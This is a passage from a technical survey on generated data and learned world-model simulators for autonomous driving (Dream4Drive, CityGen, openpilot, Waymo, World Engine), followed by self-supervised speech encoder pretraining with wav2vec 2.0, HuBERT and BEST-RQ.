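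The Waymo study controlled for the number of training steps when it used generated video to train a planner. Two versions each trained for another 40,000 steps. One used only real video, and the other used a million generated videos for the first 20,000 steps and real video for the rest. The version trained with generated video had 1.8% less error over five seconds on real recordings, 1.2% less in rain and 3.1% less at night. The generated videos used the same layouts and conditions as the real ones, so they did not supply extra rainy or night-time drives.

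### Gains from 420 generated frames

Dream4Drive edits existing recordings instead of generating whole scenes from boxes. It places a detailed 3D model of an object in a real scene, then uses a diffusion model to blend it in with suitable shadows and reflections. The 3D model gives the generator much more information about the object's shape and appearance than a box would.

Zeng and colleagues inserted ten kinds of object into seven scenes and kept six frames from each video. This gave them 420 frames, equal to 1.5% of the real training set. The added frames increase the number of training steps by only about 1.5%, which is too little to explain the gains. The images in the next table have a higher resolution than before, and "pasted" means the researchers added the 3D models without blending them in.

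| Training length | Real only | Real plus pasted objects | Real plus Dream4Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.1 | 40.1 | 40.7 |
| Double | 42.2 | 42.9 | 43.6 |
| Triple | 43.1 | 43.1 | 44.5 |

With standard training, simple pasting accounts for 4.0 of the 4.6 points gained, so most of the benefit comes from putting objects in new places rather than from the generative model. With three times as much training, pasting no longer helps, but Dream4Drive still adds 1.4 points. Replacing the seven scenes with other randomly chosen ones changed the score by no more than 0.2 points, so the 1.4-point gain is less likely to depend on a lucky choice of scenes. The 0.3-point gain at the lower resolution is less convincing.

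The remaining gain was also uneven. After triple training, average precision rose from 36.7% to 40.8% for buses and from 15.4% to 19.0% for trailers, but it fell from 45.4% to 43.9% for bicycles.

Increasing the number of generated scenes from 7 to 35 did not help either, lowering mAP from 40.7 to 39.7 with standard training and from 44.5 to 43.6 with triple training. Zeng and colleagues suggest that too many unusual scenes dilute the ordinary ones. Adding rainy and night-time versions of the original 420 frames raised mAP by 0.3 to 0.6 points.

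### From Singapore to Boston

The Dream4Drive results come from the usual nuScenes split, so they do not show whether generated data prepares a detector for an unfamiliar city. *CityGen* tests this by training on labelled recordings from Singapore and evaluating on Boston. Its generator keeps the road layouts and object boxes from Singapore but changes the appearance of the scenes, using captions that another model generates from unlabelled images of Boston.

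The lower baseline is trained only on real Singapore recordings, and the upper baseline on all of nuScenes, including Boston. The other rows add altered or generated images to the Singapore data. Map segmentation measures how well a model marks roads and other areas on an overhead map. The last column gives the average distance between the planner's path and the human driver's path.

| Training data | Detection, mAP | Map segmentation | Planning error |
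|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore only, lower baseline | 10.18 | 43.47 | 1.045 m |
| DriveDreamer | 9.97 | 44.48 | 1.048 m |
| MagicDriveV2 | 10.08 | 38.32 | 1.073 m |
| Conventional image augmentation | 11.39 | 45.60 | 1.034 m |
| Epona | 12.29 | 46.85 | 0.997 m |
| CityGen | 13.06 | 50.84 | 0.984 m |
| Both cities, upper baseline | 16.45 | 76.01 | 0.871 m |

CityGen closes 46% of the gap between the baselines in detection but only 23% in map segmentation. The smaller gain may be because changing the appearance of Singapore's streets cannot teach a model Boston's road layouts. Adding data from two generators made the detector slightly worse than one trained on Singapore alone, while ordinary image augmentation improved it.

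When the researchers replaced the Boston captions with captions from Singapore, CityGen's mAP fell to 11.24, just below ordinary augmentation. Information about Boston's appearance therefore accounts for 1.82 of the 2.88 points gained. That information came from unlabelled images of Boston, so the test city was not completely unfamiliar. The paper does not specify whether the generator had also trained on Boston recordings.

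CityGen pretrains the detector for 20 epochs on generated images, then fine-tunes it for 20 on real ones. The paper reports matching the total number of steps to each model's original schedule but doesn't give the schedule for the Singapore-only baseline, so longer training could account for part of the gain. The upper baseline is also surprisingly low. The same type of detector scores 34.5 or more on the usual nuScenes split, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

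### Can generation add new information?

A generator can produce a thousand images of an overturned lorry after training on recordings of only three. A detector trained on them encounters such lorries more often, in more places and under different lighting. But if all three lorries were white, the images contain no evidence of what an overturned tanker looks like. Information theory states the limit precisely:

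I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D, C)

The generated scenes (S) cannot contain more information about the world (W) than all the data used to train the generator (D) and the conditions (C) contain together. Information here means mutual information (I), which measures how much one thing reveals about another.

Generated data can still help, because a detector extracts only part of the information in its training set, and rare objects have little influence on its loss. Generating more of them gives them more weight, much as repeating the real examples would, but with more variety. Generated data can also add information that the detector's training set lacks, because the generator may have learned from far more data. Dream4Drive's 3D models, for example, come from general image and shape generators.

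New information can also enter through the conditions given to the generator. In CityGen, it comes from images of Boston. *Beyond Vehicle-Centric Data* (2026) uses recordings from roadside sensors to generate views from passing vehicles, and reports that adding these views improved detection on real recordings from cars. A roadside sensor can record a cyclist who is hidden from the car, so the generated views may contain objects that no car-mounted camera captured.

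The generator's own training data can be just as important. Lim and colleagues report that a detector trained on generated images of the two Korean districts reached 93.18% of the mAP of one trained on real images from there. The detector used no real images of the districts, but the generator had trained on about 24,000 labelled frames from them. The result therefore shows that a generator can pass on most of what it learned about a place and that developers can reuse those labels for new layouts, but not that they can enter a new district without recording and labelling anything there. When the researchers added existing real recordings from outside the two districts to the generated images, the detector outperformed the one trained on real images from the districts.

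In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) created training data for rare traffic situations by searching for movements of another vehicle that would make a particular planner crash. They calculated an escape path for each case and used it as the training label. A generator trained only on nuScenes then turned 50 cases per planner into video.

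Fine-tuning on these scenes reduced collisions in a simulator from 28.0% to 12.2% for one planner and from 37.5% to 19.2% for another. With the same generator and number of scenes, hand-written dangerous situations reduced the rates only to 17.9% and 34.3%. The improvement therefore depended heavily on the escape paths and on the search, which found the dangerous situations that the generator turned into images. The scenes contained no dangerous pedestrians or cyclists, so the same benefit is not yet established for them.

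These gains also came from better planning, not better perception. In 95.9% of its original collisions, the second planner had detected the other vehicle and still hit it, so training the detector on more generated examples of such vehicles would have prevented few of those crashes.

### Repeated training on generated data

Developers can repeatedly find a detector's weak points, generate scenes to address them and train it again. Yao and colleagues do this with a language-model agent that inserts objects and changes the weather. In each round, the agent works from the 75 validation scenes with the worst detection results. The final detector reached an mAP of 45.98, 4.09 points above a baseline that replays existing scenes, and used about half as many generated frames.

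But the 75 scenes are among the 150 used to compute the final score. The agent edits only training scenes, but it chooses its edits to match the validation scenes where the detector performed worst. The gain may therefore be smaller on recordings that didn't influence the edits. Checking this would require a separate test set.

Their generator also does not learn from its own videos, and each round includes the original real recordings. This avoids the risk that rare cases become rarer when developers train each new generator on video from the last. If each generator produced only 80% as many wheelchair users as its training data contained, their share would fall to 33% of its original level after five rounds. Errors in shape or movement could also accumulate. None of these driving studies tests this repeated training, so they do not show how quickly such losses would build up or how much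 real data would prevent them.

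## Learned simulators for training and testing driving policies

A driving policy needs new frames that follow from its decisions, whereas a detector can learn from a fixed set of generated images. A learned simulator generates these frames without putting a car on the road. The method works only as well as the generated consequences match real ones. Crashes and near misses are especially hard to generate correctly because driving recordings rarely contain them.

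### Why imitation alone drifts

A policy trained by imitation learns from human drivers, who are nearly always well positioned in their lane. If the car drifts 30 centimetres towards the kerb, the policy has few training examples of the view from there, so its next steering command is less reliable. Another error takes the car to a position with even fewer examples.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly this grows. Suppose a policy makes T decisions, has a small probability ε of leaving familiar situations at each one, and never finds its way back. As long as εT is small, the average number of decisions it makes in unfamiliar situations is about:

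N ≈ ε · T² / 2

If the policy recovers within k decisions, it makes only about ε · k · T decisions in unfamiliar situations. A one-minute drive with five decisions per second has T = 300. With ε at 1 in 5,000, a policy that cannot recover makes an average of 9 decisions in unfamiliar situations, while one that recovers within ten decisions makes about 0.6. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the first average and doubles the second.

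Training on more recordings of good driving lowers ε, but these recordings contain few examples of recovering from mistakes. Letting an unfinished policy make mistakes in traffic would provide those examples, but it would be dangerous.

### How a world model closes the loop

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* describes the cycle that Comma uses:

1. An encoder compresses recent camera frames into small arrays of numbers.
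2. The policy chooses a steering and acceleration command.
3. A separate vehicle model calculates where the car would go, including effects such as wind and delayed steering.
4. The world model generates the frame that the camera would record from the new position.
5. The software adds this frame to the history, drops the oldest one and returns to the policy.

In symbols, with h for the history, p for the car's position and o for the camera frame:

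aₜ ∼ π(a | hₜ), pₜ₊₁ = V(pₜ, aₜ), oₜ₊₁ ∼ w(o | hₜ, pₜ₊₁)

Here π is the policy, V the vehicle model and w the world model.

Training also needs a correct action for every generated situation, but no human drove from those positions. Comma gives the world model one second of real video from a few seconds later in the recording, along with the car's position at that time. The model then predicts a path from the simulated position to the recorded one, and the policy learns to follow it. If the policy has drifted half a metre left, the path leads it back. Without the future frames, the predicted path did not tend to return.

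Errors can also accumulate in the video, because each generated frame becomes input for the next. In 30% of training examples, Comma adds noise to the earlier frames but marks them as clean, so the model learns to produce a good frame from flawed ones.

### From reprojected to generated video in openpilot

Openpilot runs on ordinary production cars and requires the driver to supervise it. Its earlier simulator moved the pixels of recorded frames according to depth maps, which caused the problems with lighting and moving objects described above. Comma usually kept the simulated car within 4 metres of its recorded position, because the picture degraded further away. A car that brakes at 3 metres per second squared for two seconds falls 6 metres behind its recorded position, so the policy could learn small steering corrections in the simulator but hardly any braking. Other drivers also could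 not react, so a neighbouring car kept to its recorded path even if the policy swerved at it.

Comma replaced this simulator in two stages. For *openpilot 0.10*, released in 2025, a world model supplied the target paths in place of a hand-tuned planner, but the images still came from reprojection. Comma also passed those images through the new compressor to check that the policy could drive without the detail lost in compression. For *openpilot 0.11*, in 2026, a world model generated the images too. This model has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 2.5 million minutes (about 42,000 hours) of unlabelled driving video. It simulates up to seven seconds at a time at five frames per second, and runs at more than twice real speed on one graphics processor.

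Comma trained only part of this release's driving policy on simulated drives, although it describes the release as fully trained in a learned simulation. That part is the smaller network that turns the image encoder's features into driving commands. The encoder was trained separately, on outputs such as lane lines and the position of the car ahead. The release also keeps a fallback that uses the detected car ahead.

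### How a policy can exploit a simulator's flaws

Reprojection leaves smears and gaps that depend on how far the simulated car has moved from its recorded position. A policy can learn to estimate its displacement from the smears instead of from the road, which Comma calls cheating. It then steers back on course perfectly in training but fails in a real car, where there are no smears.

Its remedy in the 2025 paper was an information bottleneck, which adds random noise to the encoder's output during training. The noise limits how much information the output can carry:

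C = Σᵢ ½ · log₂(1 + SNRᵢ)

SNRᵢ is the ratio of signal power to noise power for value i. At a ratio of 3, each value carries at most one bit. Comma limited the total to roughly 700 bits, whereas an uncompressed colour image of 128 by 256 pixels takes 786,432 bits. The encoder therefore has to keep what its training rewards, such as lanes and vehicles, and discard most other details. These could include real details that matter only occasionally, such as a police officer's hand signal.

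In its 2026 release notes, Comma argues that a policy smaller than its simulator won't learn to exploit the simulator's flaws, and that better simulators will remove the need for such limits on size. A larger world model should have fewer flaws to exploit, but even a small network can detect a simple, regular one. For example, when Comma commanded a sideways shift of half a metre in the 2025 world model, the generated video showed a smaller shift on average over 1,500 runs. A policy trained on such video could learn to overcorrect, because the video shows a smaller offset than the one it has to correct. The 2026 version uses a stronger form of conditioning that makes the video follow commands more closely.

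### What the openpilot tests measured

The 2025 paper compared a policy trained only by imitation with two that trained in simulators. The closed-loop tests took place in MetaDrive, a hand-built simulator that none of the three policies had trained in.

| Test | Imitation only | Reprojected video | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned to a good lane position | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
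| Completed a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Open-loop path error | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The imitation policy had the lowest error on recordings but failed most of the driving tests, as the drift argument predicts. Because MetaDrive looks quite different from both training simulators, the two successful policies can't have passed by exploiting flaws they learned in training. However, the tests cover only lane keeping and lane changes, and they provide no evidence that generated video trains a better policy than reprojected video.

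Comma then collected about two months of driving from 500 users. They had the system switched on for 48.1% of the distance with the reprojection-trained policy and 52.5% with the one trained in the world model. The learned policies controlled only steering, while a conventional system with radar handled speed. Greater use suggests that drivers found the world-model policy at least as comfortable, but it doesn't measure safety, and the paper doesn't include data on crashes or interventions. It also doesn't describe how users got each policy, so differences between their trips could explain some of the gap.

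The 2026 release extended the method to speed control, where the short range of reprojection had been the main obstacle. In simulation, the new model settled more reliably at a reasonable motorway speed from different starting speeds. Users of the development version chose its learned speed control more often than conventional cruise control. This, too, is evidence of user preference, and the release notes contain no safety figures.

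### What Waymo and Tesla say they do

Waymo and Tesla have disclosed less, and everything in this part is their own account.

Waymo describes a Foundation Model with two encoders. One combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. The other, built with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate paths. Waymo adapts this model into three large teacher models: a Driver, a Simulator and a Critic, which scores driving. It then trains smaller student models to do the same work in the car and across hundreds of millions of simulated miles.

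Waymo trains the Driver in the Simulator using rewards and penalties. The Critic also searches real drives for poor behaviour, and Waymo generates better alternatives to use as training data. Before release, Waymo tests the revised Driver in simulation, and the Critic checks the corrections. Most of the company's driving data now comes from its own driverless cars, not from human drivers.

The Waymo World Model of February 2026 builds on Genie 3, a general video world model from Google DeepMind. Engineers can change the car's actions, the road layout, other road users or the weather, and can convert ordinary dashcam footage into the camera and lidar data a Waymo car would record. Genie 3 learned to generate rare events from two-dimensional video, and Waymo trained it further to generate them as lidar data. A generated lidar scan of a tornado is therefore an extrapolation, and there is no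 real scan to compare it with.

Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, presented a neural simulator in October 2025. According to Teslarati's report, it generates the video that a Tesla's cameras would record as the driving network acts, so Tesla can run the simulator and the network in a closed loop. Neither company's account includes figures on how closely simulated results match real driving.

### Structured outputs or one network

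Waymo and Tesla also disagree about which intermediate outputs a driving model should produce. Waymo trains its model end-to-end, and the model's parts exchange learned features, but they also output objects, their attributes and a map of the road. Waymo gives three reasons for these additional outputs. Software can check a planned path against them before the car follows it, the Simulator can run with less computation by using object positions instead of rendering every camera image, and the Critic can use verifiable facts, such as whether two vehicles overlapped.

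Supporters of purely end-to-end systems argue that people may choose the wrong intermediate outputs. For example, a box around a pedestrian doesn't show where they are looking. The companion post to *Learning to Drive from a World Model* argues that hand-coded rules cannot cope with the full variety of roads, and that only methods that improve with more computing power and data can. Comma's older planner, for example, needed careful tuning to be aggressive enough but not too aggressive. Tesla makes a similar argument and adds that end-to-end training can adjust the whole network to improve the final driving.

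Waymo's design partly answers this objection, because the learned features can carry information that the boxes leave out. But its path checks protect against a bad plan only if the information they use is right. A purely end-to-end system gives a separate check even less information to work with. None of these accounts compares the two designs with the same data and model size, so the disagreement rests on engineering judgement.

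### Simulators that have hardly seen a crash

Real recordings show mostly careful driving, so a world model trained on them can learn that the car stays on the road whatever the steering command. A policy tested in such a simulator would look safer than it is. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier models either ignored dangerous commands or distorted the scene.

The training data combined 88,000 short clips from CARLA, a hand-built simulator, with about 4.1 million real ones. In some of the CARLA clips, software chose steering and speed at random, which produced collisions and drives off the road. Adding the CARLA clips improved control of the generated video, even for normal driving. On real Waymo recordings, the difference between the commanded path and the path in the generated video fell from 1.18 to 0.86, compared with 0.58 for the real video.

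The researchers also used ReSim to choose between two driving policies in 300 scenes where one policy failed and the other succeeded. ReSim generated a video of each proposed path, and a reward model trained in CARLA scored the video.

| Method of choosing | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Always the better single policy | 47.7 |
| Vista, an earlier world model | 59.2 |
| Average of the two paths | 66.8 |
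| ReSim without CARLA clips | 69.7 |
| ReSim | 74.1 |
| Perfect choice | 94.2 |

Vista did worse than averaging the two paths, which needs no simulator. ReSim achieved 57% of the possible gain over the better single policy. That is useful, but it means the method often chose the wrong path in scenes picked for their clear contrast. Yang and colleagues leave training policies inside the model to future work.

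Video models can also generate melted or overlapping vehicles when a planner or traffic simulator gives them impossible motion, such as one car passing through another, as Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show in *Toward Physically Consistent Driving Video World Models under Challenging Trajectories*. Their system, PhyGenesis, corrects the motion before generating the video. In one example, it changes a path through a guardrail into a collision with the guardrail and a stop. On CARLA scenes involving the car itself, this correction cut the average error in the vehicles' motion from 1.78 to 0.65.

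The earlier generator DiST-4D did no better when the requested path was possible. On those CARLA scenes, a language-and-image model rated the physical realism of its videos, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.39 with impossible paths and 0.38 with the true ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a lack of crashes in the training data, but their own results only partly support that explanation. PhyGenesis scored 0.71 whether or not its generator was trained on CARLA video, though human raters preferred the version that was. A stronger base video model may account for much of the improvement over DiST-4D.

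The correction step could hide a failure. If a policy steered the car toward the guardrail and the correction moved the car around it, the policy would pass a test it should have failed. The study didn't test any driving policies, so it cannot rule this out.

### Braking distances and tyre grip

A generated car may follow a believable path and still brake harder than its tyres allow. Grip limits the combined forward and sideways acceleration:

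aₓ² + aᵧ² ≤ (μ · g)²

A car's shortest stopping distance from speed v is v²/(2μg), where μ is the friction coefficient, which depends on the tyres and road, and g is gravitational acceleration. At 20 metres per second, this distance is about 25 metres when μ is 0.8 and 102 metres when μ is 0.2. A policy that learned to brake in a simulator where icy roads behave like dry ones would start braking far too late on real ice.

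In *VehDyn*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested 12 video models. They combined CARLA's images with CarSim, a detailed simulator of tyres and suspension, and varied the vehicle, speed, manoeuvre and friction separately. They estimated each generated car's motion from its video. Ten models came within 20% of the reference score for following the right path, but none reached 92% of the reference score for responding correctly to physical conditions.

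DrivingWorld, which ranked first overall for vehicle motion, produced motion within the grip limit in 68.5% of frames, compared with 39.4% for Epona. The reference videos reached only 90%, because estimating motion from images introduces its own errors. DrivingWorld ranked only ninth for visual quality, which was a poor predictor of realistic motion.

The ranking should be interpreted cautiously because DrivingWorld and the other driving models received the intended path, while the general video models received only an opening image and a caption. The test videos also come from simulation and contain no interaction with traffic.

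These errors matter most where the video model determines how the car moves. Comma avoids some of them by calculating motion in a separate vehicle model. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a similar division. Its companion software, AlpaSim, updates the positions of the car and other road users and draws them as boxes and lane lines, which OmniDreams turns into camera video. VehDyn's ranking lists a model called Cosmos-Dreams in tenth place and cites the OmniDreams report for it. But that model was given an image and a caption without those boxes, so its rank is weak evidence of how OmniDreams performs in its intended setting.

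OmniDreams has other limits as a test environment. It was trained on about 21,000 hours of driving from 15 countries and can generate bad weather in real time, but the paths of other road users come from data prepared in advance, such as recordings. It also generates video in blocks of 8 frames for one camera or 16 frames for four cameras. A 16-frame block lasts about half a second at the training video's 30 frames per second, and a new decision by the policy cannot affect the picture during that time. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels more than 10 metres before the block ends.

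NVIDIA also reports that a policy built from OmniDreams collided in 4.2% of test scenes, compared with 6.9% for its larger Alpamayo 1.5 model. Most of the difference was in rear collisions (3.0% versus 5.3%). If traffic in that test followed recorded paths, some of those collisions may have happened only because the car behind could not brake. The preliminary result suggests that a world model contains features useful for driving, but it does not measure how realistic the simulator is.

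### Practising rare situations with World Engine

*World Engine* (2026) gives the most complete set of results, from a benchmark through to a production car, though its simulator is only partly generative. It runs a trained policy on recorded scenes and selects those in which the policy crashes or leaves the road. It rebuilds each scene from millions of small coloured blobs, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting, which can render it from new positions. A diffusion model then varies the movements of other vehicles. The policy practises by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour:

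maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ · rₜ − λ · Σₜ KL(π ‖ π₀) ]

The reward rₜ covers safety, progress and comfort, γ gives less weight to later rewards, and KL measures how far the new policy π has moved from the original π₀. λ sets the weight of the KL penalty, without which the policy might lose its ability to drive on ordinary roads.

The researchers tested several kinds of further training on 288 difficult four-second scenes. Success meant avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

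| Further training | Open-loop score | Success rate | Progress | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1 | 73.7% | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Recordings of rare scenes | 59.2 | 73.4% | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| Synthetic replays of rare scenes | 62.7 | 87.2% | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| Simulated practice, no traffic variation | 61.9 | 78.0% | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| Full World Engine | 59.8 | 88.9% | 47.7 | 70.1 |

Training on recordings of rare scenes raised the open-loop score by 12 points but did not prevent failures in closed loop. Training on synthetic replays prevented many of them, apparently in part by making the policy drive more cautiously. It made much less progress, and a car that hardly moves can avoid failure for four seconds. The full method achieved the most successes without this loss of progress. However, the test used the same simulator as the training, though with different scenes, so it cannot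 show whether the policy had adapted to the simulator's flaws.

Huawei then applied the method to a driving system trained on 80,000 hours of recordings. In its own closed-loop simulation, collisions with vehicles cutting in fell by 45.5%, collisions with pedestrians and cyclists in rare situations by 15.8%, and collisions with moving objects in ordinary scenes by 13.2%. *World Engine* acknowledges that its traffic model imitates pedestrians and cyclists less well than vehicles, which is consistent with the smaller gain for them. The study gives no underlying collision rates.

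On about 200 kilometres of roads in Shanghai, the new policy needed no safety interventions and the old policy needed one, after it accelerated towards a car that was cutting in. The example is informative, but it is very weak statistical evidence that the new policy is safer. If both policies were equally safe, a single intervention would be equally likely to occur with either one. Zero interventions in 200 kilometres is also compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as one every 67 kilometres.

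### When one model drives, simulates and judges

Waymo presents the shared origin of its Driver, Simulator and Critic as a strength because an improvement to the Foundation Model can benefit all three, but an error in the model can also spread to all three. For example, if the model represented deep, still water as wet road, the Driver would continue into it, the Simulator would show the car emerging on the other side, and the Critic would give the drive a good score. Running more simulations would then increase confidence in the Driver without exposing the error.

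Training could make this worse, because reinforcement learning increases whatever behaviour earns reward. If the Critic fails to detect a certain kind of close pass, the Driver may learn to make such passes more often.

Despite their common origin, the three models will not necessarily make the same errors, because Waymo trains them for different tasks. A simulation also contains information that the Driver has to infer. When engineers place a wheelchair user on a crossing, the Simulator's records include that person's position, so software can detect a collision by comparing coordinates even if the Driver and the Critic both fail to recognise the wheelchair. This advantage of structured outputs is limited to dangers that somebody thought to include and that the Simulator renders correctly. Comparing coordinates would not help in the water example, where the records themselves would be wrong.

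Waymo also has a separate layer in the car that checks each generated path. In its account, Waymo doesn't say what information that layer uses. If the layer relies on the Driver's object list, it has the same limitation as Li Auto's braking check, which could not detect road users missing from its input. Simple measurements, such as an unexplained lidar return in the car's path or a jolt during a real drive, would be more independent than that list.

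People outside Waymo do not know how large the problem is there. One way to measure it would be to collect failures found by people, recorded in crash reports or detected by other companies' systems, then count how many the Simulator reproduces and the Critic flags. The failures would need to be chosen without using the Critic, because its selections exclude the failures it misses.

### What agreement with road results would show

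Developers can also compare simulated and real results directly. The most convincing comparison would include several policies, some known to be poor, and would record the simulator's predictions before the road tests. If the simulator correctly ranked the policies and predicted their failure rates, developers could trust it to compare similar policies on similar roads. The fairest test would use policies that had not trained in the simulator, since the others may have learned to exploit its flaws.

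The published results fall well short of this. Comma compared two simulator-trained policies on the road, but it measured how much people used them. Huawei's single intervention suggests an improvement, as its simulations did, but confirming a 45.5% reduction would take far more driving. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a reduction that large requires about 60 interventions with the old policy and 33 with the new one. The old policy had one intervention per 200 kilometres, so each policy would have to drive about 12,000 kilometres. Collisions are much rarer than interventions, so detecting a reduction in them would take correspondingly more driving.

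Even close agreement between simulated and road results would apply mainly to the conditions in which the cars had driven. A simulator could predict performance in dry daytime traffic almost perfectly and still be wrong about ice, because the road results include hardly any driving on ice. Reporting results separately for each condition would reveal such gaps.

Developers may never have enough road data on the rarest events to compare with the simulation. They can still check parts of a simulated scene against physical tests, such as by measuring stopping distances on a wet track or scanning a dummy pedestrian in artificial fog. These tests can show whether the generated braking and sensor data are accurate, but not how a frightened driver in the next lane would react.

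## Pretraining speech encoders without transcripts

Transcribing speech doesn't change what the microphone records next, so developers can train a recogniser without a simulator. Transcripts are still the main shortage. wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and BEST-RQ are the best-known methods for pretraining an encoder without them. All three hide part of the sound and train a network to predict what is missing, but they differ in what the network predicts.

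### Finding the hidden sound in wav2vec 2.0

Pretraining with wav2vec 2.0 has five steps:

1. A small network turns the raw sound wave into one feature vector every 20 milliseconds.
2. A quantiser replaces each vector with a discrete sound unit. It picks one entry from each of two lists of 320, which allows 102,400 combinations.
3. The software masks about 49% of the feature vectors, in stretches that average 299 milliseconds, about the length of a short word. The quantiser still receives the unmasked sound.
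4. A transformer uses the sound on both sides of each gap to produce a context vector for every hidden moment.
5. The model compares that context vector with the true unit and with 100 distractors, which are units from other masked moments in the same recording.

The loss has the same form as the contrastive loss for images:

L = −log [ exp(sim(cₜ, qₜ)/κ) / Σ exp(sim(cₜ, q)/κ) ]

Here cₜ is the context vector, qₜ is the true unit, sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and κ is 0.1. The sum covers all 101 candidates. A model that cannot tell the candidates apart gives each a probability of 1/101, so its loss is ln 101, or about 4.6. If the true unit has a similarity of 0.8 and every distractor has 0.3, the true unit's probability rises to 0.60 and the loss falls to 0.52. A second term in the full loss encourages the model to use all list entries equally often.

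The distractors come from the same recording because the model could reject distractors from other speakers by voice alone, as San Roman, Khentout and colleagues explain in *Benchmarking Fast Domain Adaptation for Unsupervised Speech Units* (2026). With only one speaker in the recording, the model has to use the content of the speech.

The units are not letters or words, so fine-tuning adds an output layer that predicts letters. Baevski and colleagues train only this layer for the first 10,000 updates, then train the transformer as well. Kumar and colleagues later found that training in this order largely protects pretrained features from distortion.

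The wav2vec 2.0 result with ten minutes of transcripts also relied on a separate language model trained on text. For a smaller version of wav2vec 2.0, switching to a stronger language model cut the error on harder audiobook recordings from 15.6% to 12.9%. Even with 960 hours of transcripts, pretraining lowered the error on those recordings from 4.6% to 3.3%.

### Clustered and random targets

wav2vec 2.0 has to learn its sound units and its predictions at the same time. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, separate the two jobs. They first sort short slices of sound into 100 clusters using simple acoustic measurements. The network then predicts the cluster number of each hidden slice:

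L = −Σ log p(zₜ | X̃), summed over the hidden slices

X̃ is the partly masked recording and zₜ is the cluster number at time t. After the first round of training, the researchers cluster the network's own features into 500 groups and train again on the new cluster numbers. This resembles repeated self-training, except that the first labels come from clustering instead of a model trained on transcripts.

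The clusters are crude but consistent, so the same sound usually gets the same number. The loss counts only hidden slices, so the network has to learn which sounds tend to follow one another in order to predict them. If the loss covered only audible slices, the network could reduce it by imitating the clustering.

Chiu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Random-Projection Quantizer for Speech Recognition*, go further and use random targets. Their method, BEST-RQ, labels a slice of sound x as follows:

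y = argminᵢ ‖n(cᵢ) − n(Ax)‖

A is a matrix of random numbers, each cᵢ is one of 8,192 random vectors, and n scales a vector to length 1. The label y is the index of the nearest random vector. Neither A nor the vectors change during training. The labels are still useful because similar sounds tend to land near the same vector, and the network must use the surrounding speech to predict them.

On the harder audiobook test, BEST-RQ had a word error rate of 2.7%, compared with 2.9% for the largest HuBERT model and 3.3% for wav2vec 2.0. The networks differ in size and design, so these small gaps are weak evidence about which training targets work better. BEST-RQ's practical advantages are clearer. Whetten, Parcollet and colleagues (2024), in *Open Implementation and Study of BEST-RQ for Speech Processing*, got results similar to wav2vec 2.0's on four tasks in less than half the training time. BEST-RQ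 also suits streaming recognisers, which cannot wait for later sounds. Chiu and colleagues report that streaming recognisers pretrained with BEST-RQ had fewer errors and less delay than those pretrained with wav2vec 2.0.

### Recognisers known to use these methods

Google has published the largest example. *Google USM* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes an encoder pretrained with BEST-RQ on 12 million hours of speech in more than 300 languages. Meta's *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023) adds that the audio came from YouTube and that Google fine-tuned the model on 90,000 hours of labelled speech.

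*Anatomy of Industrial Scale Multilingual ASR* (2024), from the speech company AssemblyAI, describes an encoder trained to predict labels from eight random quantisers at once. *Responsible ASR* (2026) presents an in-house recogniser pretrained with BEST-RQ on 100,000 hours of narrow-band speech, the kind that telephone lines carry.

Neither these accounts nor Amazon's account of Alexa+ identifies the encoder used in any particular smart speaker. OpenAI's Whisper, the usual point of comparison, learned from 680,000 hours of audio paired with text, so it is not self-supervised.

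### When the training and test recordings differ

Most early studies pretrained, fine-tuned and tested on audiobooks. *Robust wav2vec 2.0* (Hsu, Sriram and colleagues, 2021) varied the type of recording used at each of these three stages separately. The table shows word error rates, in per cent, on telephone conversations for models fine-tuned on only ten hours of transcribed speech.

| Unlabelled audio for pretraining | Audiobook transcripts | Phone-call transcripts |
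|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 36.5 | 18.2 |
| Audiobooks and talks | 28.9 | 15.6 |
| Audiobooks and phone calls | 16.1 | 11.0 |
| All three | 16.9 | 10.8 |

Adding about 2,300 hours of unlabelled phone calls helped slightly more than replacing the audiobook transcripts with phone-call ones, and doing both helped most. This result is useful to a developer who has many recordings from a new setting but can't afford to transcribe them.

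The amount of unlabelled audio matters, and so does its similarity to the recordings used for fine-tuning and testing. In another test, the researchers kept the unlabelled audio at 450 hours, fine-tuned the model on transcribed talks and tested it on audiobooks. The error was 23.1% after pretraining on talks alone and 15.7% after pretraining on audiobooks alone. It was lowest, at 14.2%, when a quarter of the unlabelled audio was talks, so including audio that resembles the transcribed recordings also helps.

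A speech recogniser trained on only one kind of audio can fail on other kinds. One that was both pretrained and fine-tuned on phone calls got 99.6% of words wrong on talks. Fine-tuning the same pretrained encoder on transcribed audiobooks instead reduced the error on talks to 14.8%. The encoder's features were therefore still usable, and the failure came from combining them with an output layer that had also learned only from phone calls.

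A larger model was pretrained on audiobooks, phone calls and short sentences that volunteers read aloud for Mozilla's Common Voice project. The next table compares its results with supervised results from an earlier study. Pretraining does better than supervised training in some cases and worse in others.

| Model and transcripts | Phone calls | Common Voice | Talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, audiobooks | 27.5 | 22.5 | 9.4 |
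| Pretrained, ten hours of audiobooks | 17.1 | 21.1 | 7.7 |
| Pretrained, 960 hours of audiobooks | 13.0 | 15.3 | 5.4 |
| Supervised, five kinds of recording | 9.8 | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| Pretrained, phone calls | 7.7 | 22.5 | 5.2 |

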